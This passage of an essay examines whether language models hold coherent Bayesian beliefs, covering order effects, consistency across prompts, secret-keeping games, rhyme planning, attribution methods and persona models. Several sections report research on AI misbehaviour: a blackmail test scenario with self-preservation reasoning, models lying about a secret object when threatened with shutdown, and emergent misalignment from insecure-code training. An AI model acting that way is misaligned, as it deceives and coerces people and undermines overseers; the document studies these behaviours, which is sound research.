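A model can also easily make stable predictions without having any belief about the question. Suppose a model answers once at random and then copies that answer forever. Its forecasts satisfy the martingale property exactly, and the latent variable they reveal is just its first answer. The paper calls the property necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and its calibration results are consistent with this. On CommonsenseQA, five seed answers reduced the drift but raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20. Adding fine-tuning reduced the gap to 0.07.

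### What order costs

Rearranging the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions, as it did for the small networks trained by Xie and colleagues. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out an exactly exchangeable posterior predictive, and ask how much the dependence on order increases log loss.

Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction after reading the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over all the orders. Then

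average of KL(b ‖ q_g) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J is never negative and measures the cost of reading the examples in one arbitrary order. If the right prediction is 0.82 and a model gives 0.77 after one order and 0.87 after another, the average is exactly right, KL(b ‖ q̄) is zero, and the whole cost of about 0.009 nats is due to order.

Chlon and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random 0s and 1s. They first mixed in a 1% share of uniform guessing to avoid probabilities near zero. The 7-billion-parameter model's predictions were only 0.020 bits per token worse than the Bayesian predictions, and the 14-billion-parameter model's were 0.011 bits worse. Almost any method that counts the symbols gives a similar answer after 256 of them, so the comparison after four symbols is more informative. At that point, the smaller model's order-averaged predictions were 0.13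 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed share of 1s. The fit was looser for linear regression, where the smaller model's predictions were worse than the Bayesian ones by 0.39 bits after 25 pairs of numbers and 0.13 bits after 100.

Predictions can still be considerably sensitive to order when the average KL divergence is low. Chlon and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the predictions after two random orders is at most twice that average, measured in nats. At 0.02 bits, the bound allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points.

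They also traced the order sensitivity to positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position. In small transformers trained on coin tosses, the variance of predictions across orders was zero without positional encoding, apart from rounding error, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with any of four common encodings. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example cut this variance by a factor of 21. The same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats in a task where the first example carried special meaning.

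These experiments support the reply that exchangeability fails because of how transformers encode position. But a network that receives no information about position could hardly respond to order, so the result from the small transformers was almost inevitable. It also doesn't show that order effects are unrelated to inference, since a transformer needs the same information about position to recognise a trend, a switch of speaker or an invented list of tosses. Restarting the position numbers made Qwen's predictions of zeros and ones slightly worse, raising the loss from 0.616 to 0.636 nats, though this may be because such numbering never occurred in training.

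Averaging over orders also helps more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging Qwen's predictions over 16 orders of the examples lowered its loss by only 0.002 nats. When the task was to answer questions from retrieved passages, averaging over orders of the passages lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### When exact updating predicts worse

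The tests so far concern predictions of the next item, but other researchers ask models for the probabilities of hypotheses and check whether these change as Bayes' rule requires. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure departures from the rule with the information processing gap. According to a later paper, they obtain a prior and likelihoods for four hypotheses from the model, multiply them, and compare the result with the posterior the model gives.

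The measure goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner. For a reported posterior q over hypotheses h, given evidence x, it is

gap = Σ q(h) log (q(h) / p(h)), where p(h) ∝ P(h) × P(x | h)

After one head from the secretly chosen coin, Bayes' rule gives coin A a probability of 0.9. A model that reports 0.8 has a gap of 0.044 nats. According to *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026), the gap is zero only for Bayes' rule, so every other rule loses information on this measure, though this conclusion depends on how one measures information.

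Chen and colleagues tried several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian ones. The researchers infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified, meaning it omits or misdescribes something about how the evidence arises.

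Suppose ten articles repeat one report from a source that is right 90% of the time, and a model treats them as ten independent reports. Starting from even odds, exact updating gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one that the report is true, when the correct odds are nine to one. A model that also treated the articles as independent but updated too little would be closer to the correct odds.

There is some evidence of such caution. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' updates with those that Bayes' rule prescribes given the models' own probabilities. The correlation between the two rose steadily with model size, but all the models updated too little. The paper doesn't identify the cause, and misspecification is only one possibility.

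In other settings models update too much. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models overreacted to new data while choosing experiments. It estimated the models' beliefs and compared how far those beliefs moved with how much uncertainty was removed. For an ideal Bayesian the two are equal on average. One toss of the secretly chosen coin moves the probability of coin A from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, a squared change of 0.16, and the uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. However, the equality assumes that the data are distributed as the believer expects. If every coin in a test were coin A, an ideal Bayesian's beliefs would also move in a predictable direction, so with real data this comparison can't fully separate bad updating from a bad prior.

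A model can have a bad prior and still be coherent. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule when tested with biased coins, and that the deviations came mainly from poorly calibrated priors. This supports the latent posterior account, but only for short and simple inferences. In strategy games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs read from a model's internals followed Bayes' rule much better than its stated beliefs, but only in the early rounds. The internal beliefs' correlation with the correct updates fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple games and by turn 3 in more complex ones.

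### Agreement between separate prompts

A model can be consistent within every conversation and still contradict itself between conversations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven recent models. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives a track record for some of them. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful or careless, and the probability of closure if a reliable check showed it to be one or the other. The right answers satisfy the law of total probability:

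0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model's answers may not be coherent enough to express one posterior. Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the sum. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Some of this is noise from the choice of words. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings and separated the gaps that changed with the wording from those that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. GLM's gap varied mostly around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of it, but averaging would not remove Gemini's persistent part. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 cases.

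These data also test the reply about misspecification. In its favour, each model's direct answer was closer to the truth than the sum of its parts in at least half the cases. Working through the hidden variable therefore didn't usually help, as one would expect if the models judged the whole better than the parts. But DeepSeek V4-Pro still had a persistent gap of about 0.36, with a wide margin of error, on prompts that gave it the correct description of the situation, including every probability needed for the calculation. In every model, larger gaps also accompanied larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, although part of this correlation is unavoidable because two answers that disagree can't both be right.

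If a model's stated probabilities are incoherent, it can accept a set of bets at those probabilities that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looks for such sets. For example, a model that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. In the paper's tests, models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors and remained consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence.

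Such results show that a model can work out a posterior in writing. They are weak evidence about whether its next-token predictions are a posterior predictive, because a person can apply Bayes' rule on paper and still have inconsistent hunches. Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence, so coherence doesn't simply come from calculating for longer.

### What a failed test refutes

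The tests bear on different versions of the latent posterior account:

| Result | Refutes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A small drift or order effect | An exact posterior predictive over exchangeable sources | An approximate one |
| A large drift or order effect | Any latent variable that makes the items independent and equally distributed | Markov chains, changing hidden states, invented lists |
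| A stated posterior that differs from the stated prior times the stated likelihood | Bayesian updating with those hypotheses and numbers | A posterior over other hypotheses, or with numbers that the model doesn't state |
| Persistent disagreement between prompts | A single posterior about the facts behind all the answers | A posterior over authors or tasks that depends on the wording |

None of these failures rules out every compact latent explanation. That would require a result about all explanations of a given size, which we could get from the table of histories and futures described earlier. If a model's table of probabilities is far from every table of rank k, then no hidden Markov process with k states comes close to the model. The experiments of Golowich and colleagues don't settle whether this is the case, because their tables contain logits instead of probabilities.

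The claim that a model's predictions are exactly coherent is the easiest to refute and the least interesting. Even TabPFN, a Bayes-filtered transformer, appears to depart slightly from the martingale property. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in language models and proposes measuring how far they depart from coherence instead of treating it as all or nothing. But any result can be called "approximately Bayesian" unless someone says in advance what would count as a failure.

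An approximate account therefore has to specify the latent variable, its prior and the prediction for each of its values, and keep them the same for new prompts. It also has to specify which contexts it covers. Prompts of 50 tosses and stories about a coin are different contexts, and a good fit in one is weak evidence about the other.

It also needs a limit on the error, and on the length over which that limit applies. An excess loss of 0.02 bits per token adds up to 2 bits over 100 tokens, so the model typically gives the whole sequence about a quarter of the probability it should have. An average drift of 0.001 per toss, always in the same direction, moves the forecast by 0.1 over 100 tosses. *From Drift to Coherence* proves a bound connecting two such limits. If a model's forecasts for nearer and more distant answers differ by a KL divergence of at most ε, its average drift is at most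 a constant times √ε, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller drift requires a hundredfold smaller divergence.

Finally, the Bayesian account has to predict the model's outputs better than a simpler rule does. For a list of zeros and ones, that rule might use the share of ones so far as the probability that the next symbol is 1. After a single 1, the rule gives 0 a probability of zero, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives it one third. After 256 symbols their predictions are nearly the same, so the test has to use short lists.

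## What a model has settled before it writes it

A model's probabilities can be coherent even though nothing has yet settled what it will write. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and after a few questions the user gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, whereas a person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

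### Four animals

Suppose the object is a cat, a dog, an eagle or a salmon, all equally likely. The user asks whether it can fly and then whether it lives in water. One player picks an animal before the first question. Another improvises. For each question, the improviser finds which animals fit the answers so far and says "yes" with probability equal to the share of them for which "yes" is correct. At the end, the improviser names one of the remaining animals at random.

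| Answers and final reveal | Probability if chosen at the start | Probability if improvised |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no, eagle | 1/4 | 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4 |
| no, yes, salmon | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/4 |
| no, no, cat | 1/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| no, no, dog | 1/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

The two players produce any given transcript with the same probability, so no statistic of the transcripts can distinguish them, and neither can a joint prediction of several answers. The distribution over transcripts alone therefore doesn't show whether a player settled on an animal early.

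The improviser does what the latent posterior account describes. The latent variable is the animal that an honest player would have chosen. After two noes, the posterior gives the cat and the dog a probability of 1/2 each, and so does the posterior predictive for the reveal. A model trained on many transcripts of people playing honestly would learn to improvise like this, because this minimizes the loss. Its latent belief would be about a choice that nobody made in the current game. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a classroom version of the game and compares it to a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the answer emerges from the questions.

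### Why a transformer cannot keep a random secret

Regenerating the reply reveals a difference between the person and the chatbot because it returns each to its state just before the reply. The person's state includes a memory of the cat. A transformer's state consists of activations that fixed weights compute from the text, so the same text always gives the same activations. The only randomness comes from sampling each token. Chat services cache some activations to save computation, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the cache is also a function of the tokens.

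If a thousand conversations begin with the same words asking the model to think of an animal, and it replies "I've thought of one" in each, its internal state is identical in all of them because it is computed from the same text. That belief state can assign equal probability to a cat and a dog, but it can't contain a random choice of a cat in some conversations and a dog in others.

A model could still have a secret that depends on the text. It might always choose the cat, or choose the cat if its first reply was "Ready!" and the dog if it was "Okay!". Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could record its choice in the conversation in an encoded form, or in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Many recent models write hidden reasoning before they reply. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, many systems discard this reasoning after each turn, while some newer ones keep it. If the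 system keeps it and the model has written the animal there, the secret is again in the text, in a part that the user can't see.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. An agent that sees only the public conversation can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret open and that all its replies follow one fixed secret. Their proof assumes that either of two remaining candidates could be the secret, so the theorem applies to secrets chosen at random and doesn't rule out a model that always picks the cat.

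### Games with secret numbers and words

In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode as the host. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. A program listed all 27,216 possible numbers, removed those that conflicted with ChatGPT's answers, and guessed one of the rest.

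In every game, ChatGPT wrote that it had chosen a number, but by the seventh turn at the latest its answers had ruled out every possible number. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685, but when the program guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that only two of the digits were right. At the end of four games it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers, and in the fifth it wrote that it had forgotten the number.

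These contradictions show that ChatGPT improvised badly, which is a separate failing from having no secret number. A perfect improviser never contradicts itself, but a host that has chosen a number can if it compares digits carelessly. In simulations, games with a perfect improviser and games with an honest host both averaged 5.92 guesses. A host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes twenty questions, counts a contradiction as a loss for the model, so a perfect improviser would never lose.

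A host without a secret number can also cheat while staying consistent. Games were 41% longer when the host always gave the answer that ruled out the fewest numbers. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program draw the number, store it outside the conversation, and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the user can check at the end that the number never changed.

Baldelli and colleagues tested for a secret more directly, by making copies of a conversation. After four turns of Hangman, they asked the model to reveal its word in one copy. In five other copies, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using a different word in each. All five words fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. A model passed if it said "yes" to the revealed word and to no other. Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games. If exactly five words were possible and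 equally likely, a model that had no secret and said "yes" to each word with probability 0.2 would pass in 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8% of games, so these scores are close to what one would expect without a secret. With the best method of keeping a short private note between turns, the same models passed in 76% to 100% of games.

A model's reported choice can change even without random sampling. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model for its number in a separate copy of the conversation. They removed randomness by having GPT-4o always write its most probable token, so it could have kept the same number by following a simple rule such as "take the first number". Its reported number still changed in 43% of turns, even though another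 model found no contradictions in its answers. Luo and colleagues call the reported number the model's internal belief, but it may be only an answer the model works out when asked.

The interpretation changes when the model has written its choice down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made models state their secret object in a separate field of every reply, then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. *Lying to Win* counts this as deception. However, the models stated an object again in each copy, so they might have switched objects instead of lying. A score based only on the yes-or-no answers doesn't separate the two.

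### Predictability, plans and persistence

When people say that a model has already decided how a text will continue, they may mean any of these:

- Predictability: given the text so far, the continuation will probably have a certain feature, such as ending in a particular word.
- An internal plan: the network represents the feature before the text states it, and changing this representation changes the outcome.
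- Persistence: the feature still appears when someone changes the tokens in between.

We can measure predictability and persistence by sampling, since both depend only on the model's distribution over texts, but finding an internal plan requires access to the network's internals.

Later text can be predictable without being planned, and it may not persist if earlier text is changed. After "0, 2, 4, 6", a model will almost certainly write 20 a few numbers later, but it doesn't need to represent 20 yet, because adding 2 at each step is enough. If someone changes the next number from 8 to 9, the model may continue with odd numbers and never reach 20. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a similar series to argue that successfully predicting later tokens from activations isn't evidence of planning. The closing words "Yours sincerely" in a formal letter would probably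 survive most changes to the middle, but they don't require an early plan either, since the layout of the letter can prompt them at the end.

### Rhymes planned at the line break

Rhyming poetry provides some of the best evidence of internal plans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

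Changing these features changed the poem. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote different words in the middle of the line, leading to "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. The model usually wrote a new line to fit that word. For example, a line about a "peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

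Two candidate words were active at once, so the plan was not necessarily a settled choice. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features. They changed the plan and observed the words that followed. To measure whether a plan persists, they would have to change words in the middle of the line and see whether the rhyme survived.

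Hanna and Ameisen say a model has planned a word only if the plan causes both that word and earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" first if it is going to write "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Suppressing features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom chose earlier words in the line to fit the rhyme.

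*What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested, though the signs were weaker there. Steering at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model, and steering at the line break also worked in some. The studies' findings may differ partly because they looked for different things. *What's the plan?* concludes that models represent a family of rhymes at the end of the first line, which leaves more undecided than a particular word would.

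### Do models prepare for later tokens?

Activations can contain information about later tokens even if the model doesn't plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this information. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something for later tokens that doesn't help with the next one. The other is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this also happens to help later.

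They changed the training procedure to separate the two. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to improve predictions there and at all later positions, while their "myopic" training adjusts it only to improve the prediction at that position. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching matters.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. The network reads a series of random numbers, and some outputs require the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing the sine of each number as it arrives doesn't help with the current output but makes later outputs much easier. Ordinary transformers had errors between 0.003 and 0.1. Myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero. On ordinary text, myopic training reduced the performance of small models such as GPT-2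 only slightly, but pre-caching became noticeable in larger models, such as one with 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. It trained linear formulas to predict tokens several positions ahead from Gemma 2's activations. The formulas relied more on features that serve the next token directly than on features the paper attributed to pre-caching.

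These results don't contradict the rhyme experiments. Rhymes are rare in ordinary text, so planning them would have little effect on the average loss. A plan to write "rabbit" also helps the model choose the words leading up to it, so some of the benefit is immediate. How far ahead a model computes may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that, in transformers trained on sentences from artificial grammars, the computation before the first output mostly carried information about the next few tokens. In transformers trained to find paths through a map, it carried much more information about distant tokens.

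### Where an answer forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how predictable GPT-3.5's final answers were at every token of a response. They took one response from the model and, at each position, tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and used another model to extract the final answers. This gave the probability of each final answer at every point in the response, and required about a million tokens per response.

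One question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable final answer. At the 34th token, the model named Mia Sara, and the probability of that wrong answer jumped to nearly 100%. Some forks were at less obvious tokens, as in a maths problem where the most probable answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

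The researchers found at least one sudden change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of responses to general exam questions and none of the responses to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

A transformer without hidden text can't make a random choice and reveal it only later, as a person can. The activations just before the 34th token were the same whether "Mia" or "Robin" came next, so sampling that token settled the answer. The model's confidence at the end of the response is therefore a poor guide to what it had settled at the start. In this example, its confidence rose from about 40% at the first token to nearly 100% at the end.

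Such a jump is compatible with coherent probabilities, as long as an answer with a probability of 40% jumps to 100% four times in ten and falls to 0% otherwise.

### Removing an idea from the reasoning

A model can return to an idea after someone removes it from the text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models that write out their reasoning before acting. In one test scenario, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, and it sometimes writes that its own survival matters more than other ethical considerations. The researchers removed a sentence, sampled a new continuation, and removed the idea again if it came back. They call the number of removals needed before the idea stops coming back the sentence's resilience.

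Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, and their absence barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. This suggests that the statements about self-preservation did not drive the blackmail, although an unstated motive could still affect the reasoning.

Persistence also depends on the replacement text. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical objections. Those written by hand or taken from other responses had little effect on the decision, but sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Because a transformer has no hidden state beyond the text, a given sentence has the same effect whether a person inserts it or the model samples it, so the difference must lie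 in the sentences themselves. An edit that has little effect may show only that it didn't fit the surrounding text, so it is weak evidence that the outcome was already settled.

Some answers have no forking token. In another experiment, the prompt for an exam question included a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers chose responses that gave this answer without mentioning the hint, and copied more and more of their reasoning into a prompt that lacked the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

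### Why explanations of single tokens don't add up

An attribution graph diagrams the steps a network takes from a prompt to one output token. Its points are features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activity of others. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to find the rhyme features. They built each graph from a simplified copy of the network, which misses some of the computation and doesn't explain why the network attends to some tokens more than others. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

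Even a perfect set of graphs, one for each token, wouldn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Each graph treats all the earlier tokens as fixed, including those the model sampled. In the actress example, a graph for the final answer might show that the network copied "Mia Sara" from earlier in the response. That would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the model wrote "Mia", or what would have followed if it had written "Robin" instead. A feature's effect on the final answer includes its effect on every token sampled before that answer, and on all the texts that other samples would have produced.

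Another difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.3 each, and "Lyon" with probability 0.1. The model answers Paris 90% of the time, but its first token is "Paris" only 30% of the time. A graph for that first token would partly explain why the model answered in a single word.

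### Attempts to explain whole texts

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that traces influence through the generated text. Its graph connects tokens or sentences instead of features. Suppose an answer draws 20% of its influence from the first sentence of the prompt and 80% from a sentence of the model's reasoning, which itself draws 10% from the first sentence of the prompt and 90% from the second. The first sentence's total influence on the answer is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the second's is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Methods that count only direct influence would assign none to the second sentence.

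For a whole text, the direct influences form a matrix A, and the total influences are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the text. CAGE improved standard measures of how well such explanations match the model's behaviour by up to 40% on average. But it sets negative influences to zero, so a sentence that prevents a certain answer gets no credit for doing so. It also assumes that influences combine linearly, and Walker and Ewetz don't present it as a description of the network's internal computation.

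*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduces FlashTrace, which analyses a whole span of text at once and traces what influenced it back through the reasoning to the prompt. It is more than 130 times faster than earlier methods, which makes it practical for long reasoning. Like CAGE, it explains a text the model has written and doesn't consider the other texts the model could have written.

Policy gradients, a method from reinforcement learning, offer a way to include the alternatives. Let F(x) be 1 if a sampled text x has the feature of interest and 0 otherwise, and let z be the strength of some component of the network. The effect of a small change in z on the probability of the feature is

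d/dz E[F(x)] = E[F(x) × Σₜ d/dz log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

One can estimate the right-hand side by sampling texts and calculating how z affects the probability of each token in them. For a text of one token, the right-hand side is the change in that token's probability. Repeating the calculation for many components, at several strengths between off and normal, would identify the components that affect the outcome across all the texts the model might write.

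This is still a proposal, and the estimates may be too noisy for long texts, in which small early changes can have large effects. It also gives only an average, so a component that leads to the same answer by two different routes gets a single score, which doesn't show what happened in any particular text.

These methods don't specify which texts count as having the same outcome. One solution is to sample many answers, group those with the same meaning, and add up the probabilities in each group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings. In the Paris example, the entropy of the four wordings is 1.90 bits, while the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits, because the answers vary mostly in style. A person or another model has to judge which answers mean the same, which can be difficult for long answers that agree on some points and differ on others. Semantic entropy also measures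 how settled the meaning is but doesn't identify the cause.

Researchers could combine these approaches by choosing an outcome, sampling continuations to find the token at which its probability jumps, and drawing an attribution graph for that token. In the actress example, they would draw the graph for the choice between "Mia" and "Robin", which decided the answer. For the exam questions with a hint, one graph would not be enough, because the hint's influence was spread across all of the reasoning.

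## Whether a posterior over a hidden variable is something the model believes

The posterior in the earlier flat-Earth pamphlet example was about the author, not the Earth. The probabilities a model assigns to texts don't always show whether a posterior is about a text's author or about the world.

### The author or the Earth

Let w be the state of the world and a the kind of author. The prediction is an average over both:

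P(next | text) = Σ P(next | w, a, text) × P(w, a | text), summed over every pair of w and a

Suppose 2% of the documents that discuss the Earth's shape argue that it is flat. In those documents, 90% of the sentences about its shape call it flat, and in the others 1% do. A perfect model of these documents gives the first sentence about the Earth's shape a 3% chance of calling it flat. If that sentence does, the probability that this is a flat-Earth document rises from 2% to 65%, and the chance that the next sentence about its shape also calls it flat rises to 59%.

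These numbers don't depend on why some documents are flat-Earth documents. The Earth may certainly be round, with 2% of authors mistaken about it. Or authors may always be right, with a 2% chance that the Earth is flat. The two explanations can also be mixed:

| Prior | Earth is flat, given one flat-Earth sentence | Author is mistaken, given the same sentence | Author's next sentence calls it flat | A second author's first sentence calls it flat |
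|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of authors are mistaken | 0% | 65% | 59% | 3% |
| 2% chance that the Earth is flat | 65% | 0% | 59% | 59% |
| 1% of each | 32% | 32% | 59% | 30% |

All three priors give every document by a single author the same probability, yet the posterior probability that the Earth is flat ranges from 0 to 65%. Their predictions differ only when a document includes a second author, because both authors live in the same world but each makes their own mistakes. A good model of newspapers will predict that an astronomer quoted after a flat-Earther disagrees, which favours the prior in the first row.

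Even this evidence is limited, because a hidden variable that all the speakers in a text share may describe the setting of the story instead of the actual Earth. In a fantasy novel set on a flat world, for example, every character may agree that the world is flat.

### Beliefs of authors

Perhaps a model has no beliefs of its own and only infers those of writers. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these inferred states influence the continuation much as a real author's would.

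Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe both sets, including any contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the statements it generated were ones that type of author believes.

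No single set of beliefs fits this network, since its articles contradict one another. Andreas concludes that if a model is trained on authors with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition; the beliefs belong to the authors it models.

The same paper discusses an experiment in which real models answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained any information about the questions, so the implied author affected which answers the model gave.

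Nothing in the encyclopedia makes one set of statements truer than the other. Real authors, however, observe the same world, so information about it helps predict what many of them will write. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point against the claim that a system trained to predict text can't track the truth. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans still came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A network could therefore represent both what is true and what a particular author believes.

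### Beliefs of the Assistant

Chatbots complicate the question because developers train them to write as a particular character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as teaching a network to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. Each training example, a prompt x answered with a response y, is evidence about this character and raises the weight of characters who would respond that way. The result is a posterior over possible Assistants, which the conversation can update further.

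Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as one can discuss the beliefs of a character in a novel. Questions about what a chatbot believes would then be about what the Assistant believes. Their view is a version of the latent posterior account in which the hidden variable is the Assistant's character.

Their main evidence is that the effects of narrow training spread. Models trained to insert security holes into code also express wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. On their account, someone who secretly inserts security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training increases the weight the model gives to malicious characters. The broader change disappears if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, as expected if writing it is then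 no longer evidence of malice. Network internals provide further evidence, since one feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. If the model had stayed harmless, the explanation could have been that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better. One author replied that the training examples add security holes for no apparent reason, but the reader disputed this. The objection is harder to make against the author's other example, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by writing that the United States has 38 states.

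Some behaviour doesn't resemble that of any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. That may be right, but an account is difficult to refute if it can treat any strange behaviour as a bad portrayal.

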